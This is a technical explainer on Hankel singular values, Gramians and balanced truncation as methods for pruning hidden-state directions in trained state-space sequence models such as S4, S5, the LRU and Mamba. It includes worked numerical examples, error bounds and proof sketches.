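# Hankel singular values, balanced truncation and state pruning in trained state-space sequence models

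## What is a state-space layer, and what does it keep in its hidden state?

A state-space model (SSM) is a neural-network layer for sequences such as text, audio, or an image read one pixel at a time. At every step, the layer uses a linear rule to update a list of numbers called its hidden state, and a second linear rule to turn that list into an output. The hidden state is the layer's only memory, so the first word of a document can affect the layer's output at the thousandth word only through those numbers.

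*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) uses between 16 and 384 state coordinates in each layer of its S5 model, depending on the task. The designer picks that number before training, and training doesn't identify which coordinates could be removed without changing what the model does.

Two groups want to know which parts of its state a trained model needs. The first wants smaller models. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, point out that each update takes more computation as the state grows, and Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, call the state's size the critical quantity for the resources inference needs. The second group wants to know what the model uses its state for.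 Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger (2024), in *State Space Models as Foundation Models*, hope that linear-systems theory can help explain large models, and an obvious first step is to set aside the parts of the state that do nothing. This group needs a more thorough answer, because someone shipping a compressed model can tolerate losing a part of the state that mattered on one input in ten thousand, but that input may be the reason someone else is auditing the model.

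One way to rank directions of the state is by their Hankel singular values, a measure from control theory that combines how strongly the input drives each direction with how strongly that direction affects the output.

### The recurrence and its modes

The layer's linear core consists of two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

Here u(k) is the input at step k, x(k) the hidden state and y(k) the output. The matrix A determines how the old state carries over into the new one, B how the input enters the state, and C how the state contributes to the output. D maps the input directly to the output, so removing entries from the state does not change it. The number of entries in x is the state dimension, or order. If the four matrices stay the same at every step, whatever the input, the system is linear time-invariant (LTI).

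Suppose the state starts at zero and the input is a single 1 followed by zeros. The outputs are then D, CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. This list is the impulse response, and it fixes the system's behaviour on every input, because any input is a series of scaled and delayed pulses and the responses simply add up. (Many SSM papers write the new input into the state before reading the output, which shifts the list by one step and changes nothing else.)

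The smallest possible state is a single number. With A = 0.9, B = 1, C = 0.5, D = 0 and a starting state of 0, the inputs 1, 0, 2 move the state to 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 + 2 = 2.81, and the output at that point is 0.5 × 2.81 = 1.405. The state is a running total in which earlier inputs count for less. The three inputs can't be recovered from 2.81 alone, because many other input histories lead to the same number. A second coordinate with a different rate of fading would hold a differently weighted total of the same inputs, and the two together would narrow down the possible histories.

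A coordinate like this, with its own decay rate, is called a mode. Its multiplier λ (0.9 above) can also be complex, and then the mode rotates as it fades. With λ = 0.9i, the real part of a pulse's trace follows the decaying oscillation 1, 0, −0.81, 0, 0.66. Complex modes come in conjugate pairs so that the output stays real, and implementations usually store only one of each pair. The magnitude |λ| determines how long a mode retains a pulse. After 100 steps, a mode with λ = 0.9 retains about 0.003% of it, and one with λ = 0.999 retains 90%. If |λ| is 1 or more, the pulse never fades, so designers keep every |λ| below 1, which makes the system stable.

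When A is diagonal, the layer is a collection of such modes running in parallel, and no mode's state feeds into another's. In *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) write the impulse response of one input-output channel as a sum in which mode i contributes the product of its read weight, a power of λᵢ and its write weight. Deleting a mode removes its term from the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged.

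### The same layer in other coordinates

That picture depends on a choice of coordinates. For any invertible matrix T, replacing A, B and C by T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT changes the numbers in the state but leaves the outputs the same for every input. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) prove this in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* and build their S4 model on it.

An example with two modes shows why it matters for deletion. Let the multipliers be 0.9 and 0.5, and let all write and read weights be 1. A pulse produces the outputs 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854. Now describe the same state by the sum s and the difference d of the two modes. The equations become

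s(k+1) = 0.7 s(k) + 0.2 d(k) + 2 u(k)

d(k+1) = 0.2 s(k) + 0.7 d(k)

with output y = s. The input never writes to d and the output never reads d, so d looks like dead weight. But delete it and the response becomes 2, 1.4, 0.98, 0.686. The difference coordinate was filling up from s and leaking back into it. A glance at B and C is therefore not enough to find removable state, and "coordinate 17 of this layer" names something only relative to a basis. The natural object is a direction, meaning any line in state space, usually a mixture of modes.

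The reachability and observability of a direction don't depend on how the state is described. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs can drive the system there from rest (this literature usually calls this controllability). A direction is observable if a displacement along it eventually shows in the outputs. In the example, d is both reachable and observable, through s. If a direction is completely unreachable or completely unobservable, deleting it doesn't change the outputs when the system starts from rest. In trained layers, the practical question is how reachable and how observable each direction is, which is measured with matrices called Gramians.

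Numerical precision also limits the choice of coordinates. S4's initial matrix A can be diagonalised in exact arithmetic, but Gu, Goel and Ré show that the required T has entries as large as 2^(4N/3) for a state of size N. At N = 64 that is above 10²⁵, far too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to handle accurately.

### From S4 to Mamba

That matrix comes from HiPPO, a theory of how to compress a growing history into a fixed number of coefficients. With it, the state coordinates start out as the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the past input that weights recent input more heavily. Initialising an earlier SSM with the HiPPO matrix instead of a random A raised its accuracy on a digit-recognition test from 60% to 98%. Diagonalising the HiPPO matrix is numerically unstable, so S4 kept A as a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction.

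DSS, by Gupta and colleagues, dropped the correction and performed about as well. Gu, Gupta and colleagues then explained this result by showing that the truncated matrix yields the same impulse response in the limit of an infinitely large state, and they introduced a simpler diagonal version, S4D. All these models describe A in continuous time and convert it with a learned step size Δ, so that a continuous rate a becomes the multiplier λ = exp(Δa). As *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) stresses, the modes depend heavily on Δ. A common initial decay rate of −1/2 gives |λ| = 0.95 at Δ = 0.1 and 0.995 at Δ = 0.01, so memory lasts ten times as long at the smaller step size.

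S4, DSS and S4D run a separate small system for every feature channel, and a later linear map mixes the channels. A layer with 128 channels and 64 coordinates per channel thus holds 8,192 numbers in its state. S5 instead uses one system that takes all channels as input and outputs all channels. Its state can be far smaller, and each coordinate can receive from and contribute to every channel. Removing a third of the state therefore means something different in S5, where each deleted coordinate may have served all the channels rather than just one.

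*Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), which keeps S5's layout but drops HiPPO and the continuous-time formulation. The LRU learns the magnitude and angle of each λ directly, in a form that keeps the magnitude below 1.

Unlike the models described so far, which are LTI once trained, Mamba computes its write map, read map and step size from the current token, so one token can overwrite much of the state and the next can leave it almost untouched. Such models, including Mamba's successor Mamba-2, are called selective, and they have no single impulse response. Mamba's layout is also classified in different ways. Amo Alonso and colleagues list it as one many-input system, whereas Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, group it with the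 per-channel designs. Both classifications are reasonable, since every channel has its own state but the read and write maps depend on all channels.

### The block around the linear system

The recurrence is one part of a block, and a model stacks several blocks. Orvieto and colleagues use six, and in each one, normalisation first rescales the incoming features and the linear recurrence then runs along the sequence. Next, a gated linear unit multiplies features by learned factors between 0 and 1, and a skip connection adds the block's input to the result. S5 blocks are similar but have a slightly simpler gate. Mamba places a projection and a short convolution before the SSM, and multiplies the SSM's output by a second, nonlinear branch of the input.

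Keeping the memory linear need not reduce accuracy. When Orvieto and colleagues removed the tanh nonlinearity from an ordinary recurrent network inside this architecture, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 50.4% on an arithmetic task and from 69.9% to 72.2% on images read pixel by pixel. The gates and nonlinearities between the recurrences supply the nonlinear processing that the recurrences lack.

In S4, S5 and LRU models, the gates act on one time step at a time, so within the stack only the recurrence moves information between time steps. Control theory describes the recurrence exactly, which helps when choosing what state to delete, but it doesn't cover the gates. A later gate may shut off a state direction with a strong linear output, or amplify the effect of a weak one.

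### Measuring size and testing removal

Two norms measure the size of a linear system, or of the error introduced by shrinking it. The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which the system can amplify an input's energy norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For a single mode, Gwak and colleagues compute it as the size of the write weights times the size of the read weights, divided by 1 − |λ|. The one-number system above (0.9, with weights 1 and 0.5) has an H-infinity norm of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. A constant input of 1, held for a long time, approaches that gain as the state climbs towards 10 and the output towards 5.

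The H2 norm is the root of the total energy in the impulse response. For the same mode it is 0.5 / √(1 − 0.81), or about 1.15. The two can disagree about which mode is the weaker. Compare a fast mode (λ = 0.5, combined weight 1) with a slow, faint one (λ = 0.99, combined weight 0.1):

| Mode | H-infinity norm | H2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, strong | 2 | 1.15 |
| Slow, faint | 10 | 0.71 |

Pruning by worst-case gain would remove the fast mode first, while pruning by pulse energy would remove the slow one first. Both norms are valid, but they measure responses to different inputs, and the inputs a trained layer receives may not match either.

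The direct way to find out is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution from the trained model and seeing what changes. (Machine-learning papers also use the word for retraining a model without some design feature, which is a different experiment.) One can set the component to zero or to its average over some data. If the mode above has settled at 10 under a constant input, zeroing it shifts the output by 5, while replacing it with its average leaves the output unchanged. Zeroing would suggest that the mode is important, although it carries no information that distinguishes one moment from another. Gwak and colleagues prune by masking, which amounts to setting components to zero permanently.

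### The tests

Most experiments on LTI models use Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with long inputs. The descriptions, state dimensions and accuracies below come from Smith and colleagues.

| Task | What the model must decide | Length | Chance | S5 state dimension | S5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Result of nested operations such as min and max | up to 2,000 | 10% | 16 | 62.2% |
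| Text | Whether a film review, read by character, is positive | up to 4,096 | 50% | 192 | 89.3% |
| Retrieval | Whether two citations are equivalent | up to 4,000 each | 50% | 256 | 91.4% |
| Image | Class of a greyscale photograph, read by pixel | 1,024 | 10% | 384 | 88.0% |
| Pathfinder | Whether a dashed line joins two points | 1,024 | 50% | 256 | 95.3% |
| Path-X | The same, in a larger image | 16,384 | 50% | 256 | 98.6% |

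Path-X sequences are sixteen times as long as Pathfinder's, yet S5 used the same state dimension for both, so sequence length alone does not determine the state dimension a designer chooses. Selective models do poorly on the six tasks. Amo Alonso and colleagues trained Mamba on them themselves and got an average of 66.6%, compared with published averages of 86 to 87% for S4, S5 and the LRU. They had no explanation for the gap.

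Three smaller image tests are also common. Sequential MNIST presents each handwritten digit as a sequence of 784 pixels, and its permuted version shuffles the pixels of every image in the same fixed order. Sequential CIFAR is the Image task in colour.

Language models need other measures, such as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even guess among 20 tokens. On WikiText-103, S4 reached 20.95, against 20.51 for a comparable Transformer. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when people can guess it from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In passkey retrieval, the tester hides a short number in a long stretch of filler text and asks for it at the end. A model could fail this test completely with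 little effect on its perplexity, because the number accounts for only a handful of tokens among thousands.

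## What do Hankel singular values measure, and how are they computed?

Reachability and observability are yes-or-no properties, and a trained layer nearly always has both, because gradient descent almost never finds the exact weights that would make a direction unreachable or unobservable. Moore (1981) noted in *Principal component analysis in linear systems* that an arbitrarily small change to a model can change the dimension of its reachable subspace, which causes numerical problems for textbook control-theory methods of finding the smallest adequate state. Moore restated the theory in terms of how a system responds to injected signals, which allows a direction to be weakly reachable or weakly observable.

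### The two Gramians

Suppose a layer started from rest long ago. Its present state is a weighted sum of everything that came in:

x = B u(−1) + AB u(−2) + A²B u(−3) + …

The controllability Gramian P multiplies each of these weights by its own conjugate transpose (marked with an asterisk, and just the transpose when the numbers are real) and adds up the results:

P = BB* + A BB* A* + A² BB* (A*)² + …

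Now let the input stop. From state x the layer goes on to output Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on, and the observability Gramian Q does the same sum for those weights:

Q = C*C + A* C*C A + (A*)² C*C A² + …

Both sums converge when the system is stable. Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms, though. Multiplying P by A on the left and A* on the right shifts every term one place along, so the result is P without its first term, BB*. The same trick works for Q, which gives the two discrete Lyapunov equations:

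APA* − P + BB* = 0

A*QA − Q + C*C = 0

These are linear equations in the entries of P and Q, and each has exactly one solution when A is stable.

In the two-mode system with multipliers 0.9 and 0.5 and all write and read weights equal to 1, every entry of P is a geometric series. The slow mode's diagonal entry is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, the fast mode's is 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, and the off-diagonal entry is 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82. Because the write and read weights are equal, Q is the same matrix. The off-diagonal entry is large even though the modes never feed each other, because every input pushes both of them the same way. Schwerdtner and colleagues point out that, in general, a diagonal or block-diagonal A does not make P and Q block-diagonal.

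### Gramians as energies

The minimum energy (sum of squared values) of an input history that leads to a state x is x*P⁻¹x. If the layer is in state x and the input stops, the outputs that follow have total energy x*Qx. *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers* (Ezoe and Sato, 2024) gives both formulas for continuous time, and they take the same form in discrete time.

A single mode with λ = 0.9 and write weight 1 illustrates the first formula. One pulse of size 1 brings the state to 1 and uses energy 1. Spreading the input over many steps, with 0.19 at the last step, 0.171 at the step before, 0.154 before that, and so on, also brings the state to 1 but uses energy of only 0.19, which is 1/P.

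With two modes the costs interact:

| State (slow mode, fast mode) | Least input energy to reach it | Output energy released from it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.36 | 5.26 |
| (0, 1) | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| (1, 1) | 0.80 | 10.23 |
| (1, −1) | 2.76 | 2.96 |

Exciting both modes takes less input energy than exciting the fast one alone, because any input that excites the fast mode also excites the slow one, and cancelling that takes more input.

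The energy in the middle column is the minimum, which assumes an ideal input and unlimited time. Real text or pixels may never come close to that input. P is also the covariance of the state when every input channel carries independent random noise of variance 1. The inputs to a layer deep inside a trained network look nothing like such noise, which is one reason to estimate Gramians from a model's activations instead.

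### From past inputs to future outputs

Hankel singular values combine the two Gramians into a single ranking. Stanford's *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001) describes the current state as a summary of everything about the past that is needed to determine future outputs, ignoring future inputs. The Hankel operator maps past inputs to these future outputs. The first row of its matrix is CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, and each later row is the one above it shifted one place to the left. The matrix D does not appear because it maps inputs to outputs without going through the state.

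For the two-mode system the matrix begins

2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854, …

1.4, 1.06, 0.854, …

1.06, 0.854, …

The Hankel matrix has infinitely many rows, but each row from the third on is 1.4 times the row above it minus 0.45 times the row two above it, where 1.4 is the sum of the two multipliers and 0.45 is their product. So only two rows are linearly independent, and the matrix has rank 2.

The rank of the Hankel operator is also the smallest possible state dimension. In a system with r state coordinates, past inputs affect future outputs only through those r numbers, so the rank is at most r. A state with fewer coordinates than the rank therefore can't reproduce the same outputs. Removing all unreachable and unobservable directions leaves a state whose dimension equals the rank. This dimension, called the McMillan degree, can be smaller than the number of modes the layer was built with. In a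 layer with one input and one output, two modes with the same multiplier can always be replaced by one, so together they add at most one to the rank. In a many-channel layer such as S5, both may be needed, since they can take input from and send output to different combinations of channels.

The Hankel operator has a singular value decomposition, like any matrix of finite rank. Glover (1989), in *A Tutorial on Hankel-Norm Approximations*, writes it as a sum over pairs of past input and future output patterns. If the i-th input pattern is fed in with total energy 1 and then stops, the system produces the i-th output pattern with energy σᵢ². The numbers σᵢ are the Hankel singular values (HSVs). The largest HSV is the maximum energy norm of the output after a unit-energy input stops.

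The remaining Hankel singular values measure how far the system is from simpler ones. Adamyan, Arov and Krein (1971), in *Analytic properties of Schmidt pairs for a Hankel operator*, studied how well infinite Hankel matrices can be approximated by others. Their main result, as Glover states it, is that the best approximation by a Hankel operator of rank k has an error of exactly σₖ₊₁, where the error is the largest singular value of the difference. According to lecture notes from MIT (2004), an arbitrary linear map of the same rank does no better, so the error does not increase when the approximation must also be a Hankel operator, meaning one that comes from an actual linear system with a smaller state.

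That theorem guarantees that a good small system exists. Glover's 1984 paper characterised all the optimal small systems in continuous time and bounded their worst-case gain error. *All optimal Hankel-norm approximations and their L∞ error bounds in discrete-time* (2005) did the same for discrete-time systems, which are the kind that sequence models run. Balanced truncation, which goes back to Moore, is a simpler procedure, and Glover notes that nobody had shown it to be optimal in any sense.

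### Why the product PQ gives the answer

The Hankel operator H is an infinite matrix, but we can compute its singular values from n × n matrices because past inputs affect future outputs only through the state, which has size n. *Balanced Realization* (Frazzoli, 2011) writes the operator as a product H = OR. The wide matrix R = [B, AB, A²B, …] maps past inputs to a state, and the tall matrix O, which stacks C, CA, CA², …, maps that state to future outputs. The Gramians are then P = RR* and Q = O*O.

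The squared singular values of H are the nonzero eigenvalues of H*H, which equals R*O*OR, or R*QR. Moving a factor from the front of a product to the back leaves its nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so RR*Q has the same ones. And RR*Q is PQ. Hence

σᵢ = √(i-th eigenvalue of PQ)

and an n-by-n matrix is enough. (Schwerdtner and colleagues at one point call the HSVs "the singular values of the product PQ", which would be wrong as a recipe. Their formal definition has the eigenvalues and the square root.)

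Changing coordinates with an invertible matrix T replaces P by T⁻¹P(T⁻¹)* and Q by T*QT. The product PQ becomes T⁻¹(PQ)T, which has the same eigenvalues. They must stay the same because the Hankel operator depends only on the relation between inputs and outputs, which a change of coordinates doesn't affect.

Unlike the Hankel singular values, P and Q each depend on the choice of state coordinates. Multiplying a mode's write weight by 10 and dividing its read weight by 10 doesn't change the function the layer computes, but it makes the mode's entry in P 100 times larger and its entry in Q 100 times smaller. Large activations in a state coordinate are therefore poor evidence that it matters. Ezoe and Sato's informal account, in which balanced truncation ignores the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues of P and of Q, is accurate only in coordinates where the two matrices are equal.

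In the sum-and-difference description of the two-mode system, the difference coordinate d appeared unused in B and C, but its Gramian entries are 2.96 in P and 0.74 in Q. This is because the infinite sums include input that reaches d through the sum s and the effect d has on the output through s. The eigenvalues of PQ are 35.70 and 0.39 in either description, so the HSVs, their square roots, are 5.98 and 0.62.

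### Balanced coordinates

An HSV belongs to a direction only once there are coordinates in which P and Q are the same diagonal matrix. Moore called a system in this form "internally balanced". The standard construction, which Schwerdtner and colleagues use on their trained layers, has four steps:

1. Solve the two Lyapunov equations for P and Q.
2. Factor each Gramian as a matrix times its own conjugate transpose, P = LL* and Q = SS*. The Cholesky decomposition does this.
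3. Compute the singular value decomposition S*L = UΣV*. The diagonal of Σ already holds the HSVs, in decreasing order.
4. Set T = LVΣ^(−1/2). Its inverse is Σ^(−1/2)U*S*, and the balanced system is T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B, CT.

Substituting this T into the change-of-coordinates rules turns both P and Q into Σ. The construction works only if every HSV is positive, so any exactly unreachable or unobservable direction must be removed first.

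In these coordinates, reaching the state with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere takes an input energy of at least 1/σᵢ, and that state then produces an output energy of σᵢ. A direction with σ = 10 takes at least 0.1 to reach and produces 10, while one with σ = 0.1 takes at least 10 and produces 0.1. Directions that are hard to reach are now also hard to observe, by the same factor, so it is reasonable to rank them by one number.

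The two-mode example already has P = Q, so balancing only rotates the state onto the eigenvectors of P. The leading direction is (0.93, 0.36), with σ = 5.98, and the other is (−0.36, 0.93), with σ = 0.62. Both mix the two modes, so deleting the weaker balanced direction is not the same as deleting the fast mode, even though the two directions are only about 21 degrees apart. The Hankel matrix in this example is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so we can check the HSVs by comparing their sum with the sum of its diagonal, 2 + 1.06 + 0.72 + …, which must be equal. Both are 6.60.

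With unequal weights, T is usually not a rotation, so each balanced direction is described by two vectors. Column i of T is the direction in which the state moves when coordinate i changes. Multiplying the state by row i of T⁻¹ gives the value of coordinate i. Ablating a balanced direction requires both vectors, because subtracting the state's orthogonal projection onto column i would remove the wrong multiple of that column.

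### What the calculation looks like for a trained layer

For a diagonal recurrence the Lyapunov equations have a solution that fits on one line:

P_ij = b_i b_j* / (1 − λ_i λ_j*)

Here b_i is the row of write weights for mode i. Q has the same form, with the read weights on top and the conjugate on the first multiplier instead of the second. A single mode gives

σ = |b||c| / (1 − |λ|²)

where the bars mean the length of the weight vector if there are several channels. For λ = 0.9 with weights 1 and 0.5 that is 2.63. The H-infinity norm of the same mode was 5, and for one mode the two always differ by the factor 1 + |λ|. So, taken one mode at a time, HSVs favour slow modes much as worst-case gain does. Of the two modes whose norms disagreed earlier, the slow, faint one has σ = 5.03 and the fast, strong one 1.33.

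The LRU partly corrects for this by multiplying the write weights of each mode by √(1 − |λ|²). *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models* (Forgione, Mejari and Piga, 2024) explains that this gives the state the same power as the input. The diagonal of the Gramian P then no longer depends on how slow a mode is, but the diagonal of Q still does. With all learned weights at 1, a mode with λ = 0.999 has σ of about 22 in an LRU, compared with 500 under the uncorrected formula.

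The formula as Chahine and colleagues print it has no conjugates, so it is correct for real multipliers but not for complex ones. For λ = 0.9i with a write weight of 1, the correct entry is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, while the version without conjugates gives 1/(1 + 0.81) = 0.55. The entry for this slowly fading mode comes out almost ten times too small because the mode also rotates.

Storing only one mode of each conjugate pair and taking the real part of the output creates a second complication, because HSVs can be computed from either the stored complex matrices or the real-valued system they implement. Forgione and colleagues use the complex matrices. For the mode above with a read weight of 1, this gives a single HSV of 5.26, while the real-valued system has two state coordinates, with HSVs of 2.91 and 2.36. Both conventions are defensible, but papers that choose differently will report spectra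 of different length and scale for the same layer.

The computation is rarely an obstacle once A is diagonal. For a general A, Schwerdtner and colleagues note that rewriting the Lyapunov equation as one large linear system takes on the order of n⁶ operations, while the usual Bartels-Stewart algorithm takes n³. At n = 384, the largest S5 state in the Long Range Arena experiments, that is roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ and 57 million operations. Forgione and colleagues note that the diagonal formula needs only n² divisions, which is about 147,000 at this size. Schwerdtner and colleagues get the same scaling for a recurrence made of 2-by-2 rotation blocks. Finding the eigenvalues of PQ still takes n³ operations, since that matrix is full. None of these operation counts depends on the length of the sequence.

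S5 and the LRU need one such calculation per layer, while S4, DSS and S4D need one per channel, so each channel has its own list of HSVs.

### When neighbouring values nearly coincide

Chahine and colleagues write the HSVs as the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix (P^½QP^½)^½. By a theorem of Weyl's, a small change in that matrix moves each HSV by no more than the size of the change, but there is no such guarantee for the corresponding directions.

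If two HSVs are exactly equal, P and Q in balanced coordinates are both σ times the identity on that pair of states, and they stay that way under any rotation of the pair. Any two perpendicular axes in that plane are therefore equally valid, and the pair the software returns depends on the algorithm. When two HSVs are nearly equal, small changes to the system can rotate the directions a lot. For example, suppose P = Q, with diagonal entries of 1.01 and 1.00 and zeros off the diagonal. If a training step adds 0.01 to the off-diagonal entries, the HSVs change only slightly, to 1.016 and 0.994, but the directions rotate by 32 degrees. With diagonal entries of 2 and 1, the same step would rotate them by about half a degree. In both cases, the plane spanned by the two directions stays the same.

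Chahine and colleagues tracked the HSVs of a small LRU layer with eight state coordinates during training on sequential MNIST. The values mostly stayed well apart, but two occasionally crossed, so they had to use a matching algorithm to guess which value after a training step continued which value before it. Schwerdtner and colleagues also encountered crossings, which make individual HSVs non-differentiable with respect to the weights, although their sum remains differentiable.

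A claim about a layer's fifth direction therefore requires the fifth HSV to be clearly separated from the fourth and sixth. If the fourth through ninth values are close together, the individual directions can depend on the software, but the six-dimensional subspace they span does not. A cutoff between the sixth and seventh values then keeps a largely arbitrary half of that subspace.

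## What does balanced truncation delete, and how large can the error be?

Balanced truncation keeps the r balanced coordinates with the largest HSVs and deletes the rest. To see what goes, split the balanced matrices into blocks, with the kept coordinates first:

A = [A11 A12; A21 A22], B = [B1; B2], C = [C1 C2]

The truncated system is (A11, B1, C1, D), with D unchanged. Without B2 and C2, the input no longer directly affects the removed coordinates, and they no longer directly affect the output. Without A12 and A21, the kept and removed coordinates no longer affect each other. Resetting the removed coordinates to zero at every step, before they are used, would give the same outputs.

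In the two-mode system with multipliers 0.9 and 0.5, the leading balanced direction is (0.93, 0.36). Keeping only that direction gives a multiplier of 0.93² × 0.9 + 0.36² × 0.5, which is 0.847 before rounding the direction, and write and read weights of 1.296 each. The responses to a single pulse are:

| Steps after the pulse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two modes | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.854 | 0.350 | 0.042 |
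| Truncated to one | 1.679 | 1.422 | 1.204 | 1.020 | 0.318 | 0.011 |

The single mode is a compromise between the two original modes. It starts too low, then runs too high for a while, and by step 31 is only about a quarter of the correct value. The absolute error there is only about 0.03, but it would affect a later layer that amplifies faint traces of distant input.

### The calculation in practice

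Software doesn't usually build the whole balanced system and then cut it. The square-root method, which Schwerdtner and colleagues use, starts from the same factors as before, P = LL* and Q = SS*, and the same singular value decomposition S*L = UΣV*. It then keeps only the first r columns of U and V and the top-left r-by-r block of Σ, and forms two narrow matrices:

T_r = L V_r Σ_r^(−1/2)

W_r = S U_r Σ_r^(−1/2)

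The truncated matrices are A_r = W_r*AT_r, B_r = W_r*B and C_r = CT_r. Multiplying a full state by W_r* gives its kept coordinates, and T_r turns those coordinates back into a full state. W_r*T_r is the identity, which is useful for checking an implementation. Schwerdtner and colleagues print W_r and T_r with the factors L and S interchanged and transposed, and those versions generally fail this check. Only the kept HSVs appear under the inverse root, so discarded HSVs close to zero don't cause division by tiny numbers.

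The factors L and S aren't unique, and a different choice can change the entries of A_r. *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) proves that the choice doesn't affect the truncated system's input-output behaviour if σᵣ > σᵣ₊₁.

### Getting the diagonal form back

A_r is generally a full matrix, even if the layer started with a diagonal one, and this can cancel the computation saved by shrinking the state. Multiplying a state of 384 coordinates by a diagonal A takes 384 multiplications at each step, while multiplying a state of 38 coordinates by a full A_r takes 1,444. Full matrices also make training slower. S5 computes all the states of a sequence in parallel with a scan, which combines the updates of neighbouring steps by multiplying their matrices, and this takes little computation only when the matrices are diagonal.

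An eigendecomposition A_r = VMV⁻¹, with M diagonal, fixes this. M replaces A_r, V⁻¹B_r replaces the write matrix B_r, and C_rV replaces the read matrix C_r, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Ezoe and Sato use this method to convert their reduced systems back into DSS layers. Because each channel in those layers has one input and one output, they can multiply each write weight by the matching read weight and store only the products.

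The new layer has the same form as the old one and is smaller, but its modes are new. For example, the multiplier 0.847 was not in the original layer. The stored coordinates are no longer balanced, so the HSV ranking doesn't apply to them. The step also assumes that A_r has a full set of eigenvectors, as almost every matrix does, and that V is well-conditioned enough to keep rounding errors from dominating the result.

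Balanced truncation of a stable system produces a stable reduced system. This matters because an LRU layer can only store multipliers with magnitude below 1, so an unstable reduced system couldn't be written back into it.

### Two bounds on the error

Let G be the original system and G_r the truncated one. The H-infinity norm of their difference satisfies

‖G − G_r‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ)

Enns and Glover derived this bound for continuous time in 1984. *An Error Bound for a Discrete Reduced Order Model* (Al-Saggaf and Franklin, 1987) gave a discrete-time bound. Hinrichsen and Pritchard improved the discrete-time bound in 1990 to match the continuous-time result, according to *Discrete System Order-Reduction via Balancing Transformation Using Singular Perturbations* (Al-Takrouri and Gajic, 2005).

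No linear system with r state coordinates, however it is constructed, can have an error below σᵣ₊₁. *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms* (2020) derives this from the theorem of Adamyan, Arov and Krein. Their theorem concerns the Hankel operator, which covers only the output after the input stops. The H-infinity norm covers all the output, so it can't be smaller than the Hankel operator's norm.

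The lower and upper bounds on the error can be far apart. For example, a layer that outputs its input from 100 steps earlier has a Hankel matrix with a single diagonal line of ones, so it has 100 HSVs, all equal to 1. (A diagonal recurrence can't produce this delay exactly but can approximate it arbitrarily closely.) The layer's gain is also 1, because it only delays the signal. Deleting the entire state therefore produces an error of 1, while twice the sum of the HSVs is 200. When the HSVs are exactly equal, the upper bound drops to 2, because equal values deleted together count only once. But if they differ slightly, as they would in a trained layer, the bound is about 200 again, while the actual error stays close to 1.

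The lower bound on the error is more informative for this layer. With 99 coordinates, the worst-case error is still at least 1, and a system that always outputs zero already achieves an error of 1. So a delay can't be approximated in the worst case with even one coordinate fewer.

### Why the upper bound holds

Wang, Doyle and colleagues, in *Model Reduction of LFT Systems*, give a short discrete-time proof that removes one value at a time. It uses an energy argument. Suppose that at every step the new state and the output together have no more energy than the old state and the input together. If the system starts from a zero state and we sum this inequality over all steps, the state energies cancel between neighbouring steps, so the total output energy is no larger than the total input energy. The system's H-infinity norm is therefore at most 1.

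To bound the error from removing the Hankel singular value σₙ, we first rescale the layer so that this value becomes 1. We then run the full and truncated systems on the same input and take half the difference of their outputs. If this combined system has norm at most 1, the error is at most 2 for the rescaled layer, and therefore at most 2σₙ for the original.

Wang and colleagues show this by describing the combined system with weighted sums and differences of the two states. The Lyapunov equation for P limits how far inputs can move the state, and the one for Q limits how much output the state can produce. In these coordinates, the two limits together imply the energy inequality.

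To repeat the argument for σₙ₋₁, the truncated system would seem to need Lyapunov equations of its own, with the remaining HSVs as their solution. It almost has them. Writing Σ₁ and Σ₂ for the kept and removed HSVs, the kept block of the first equation is

A11 Σ₁ A11* − Σ₁ + B1B1* = −A12 Σ₂ A12*

The proof still works because the right-hand side, though not zero, is never positive. The next removal therefore introduces an error of at most 2σₙ₋₁, and by the triangle inequality the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each removal. The proof never uses the order of the HSVs, so deleting any set of balanced coordinates, say only the fifth, introduces an error of at most twice the sum of their HSVs.

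Because of the leftover term, a truncated discrete-time system isn't exactly balanced. The one-mode system above has an HSV of 5.93, while the corresponding HSV of the full system is 5.98. The difference is small here, but anyone who truncates in several rounds should recompute the Gramians each time.

### Checking the bounds on small systems

If a layer has only one mode, deleting it leaves just D, so the error is the mode's H-infinity norm, σ(1 + |λ|). For the mode with λ = 0.9 and σ = 2.63, the error is 5 and the upper bound, 2σ, is 5.26. At λ = 0.999 the error is 1.999σ, so the upper bound is nearly tight for slow modes. At λ = 0 the mode retains its input for a single step, and the error equals the lower bound, σ.

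In the two-mode example, a constant input of 1 eventually produces an output of 10 + 2 = 12. After truncation to order one, it produces 10.96. The difference of 1.04 is the largest gain error at any frequency, which is the H-infinity error. The removed HSV is 0.621, so the error must lie between 0.62 and 1.24. Deleting the 0.5 mode without changing coordinates would give an error of 2.0.

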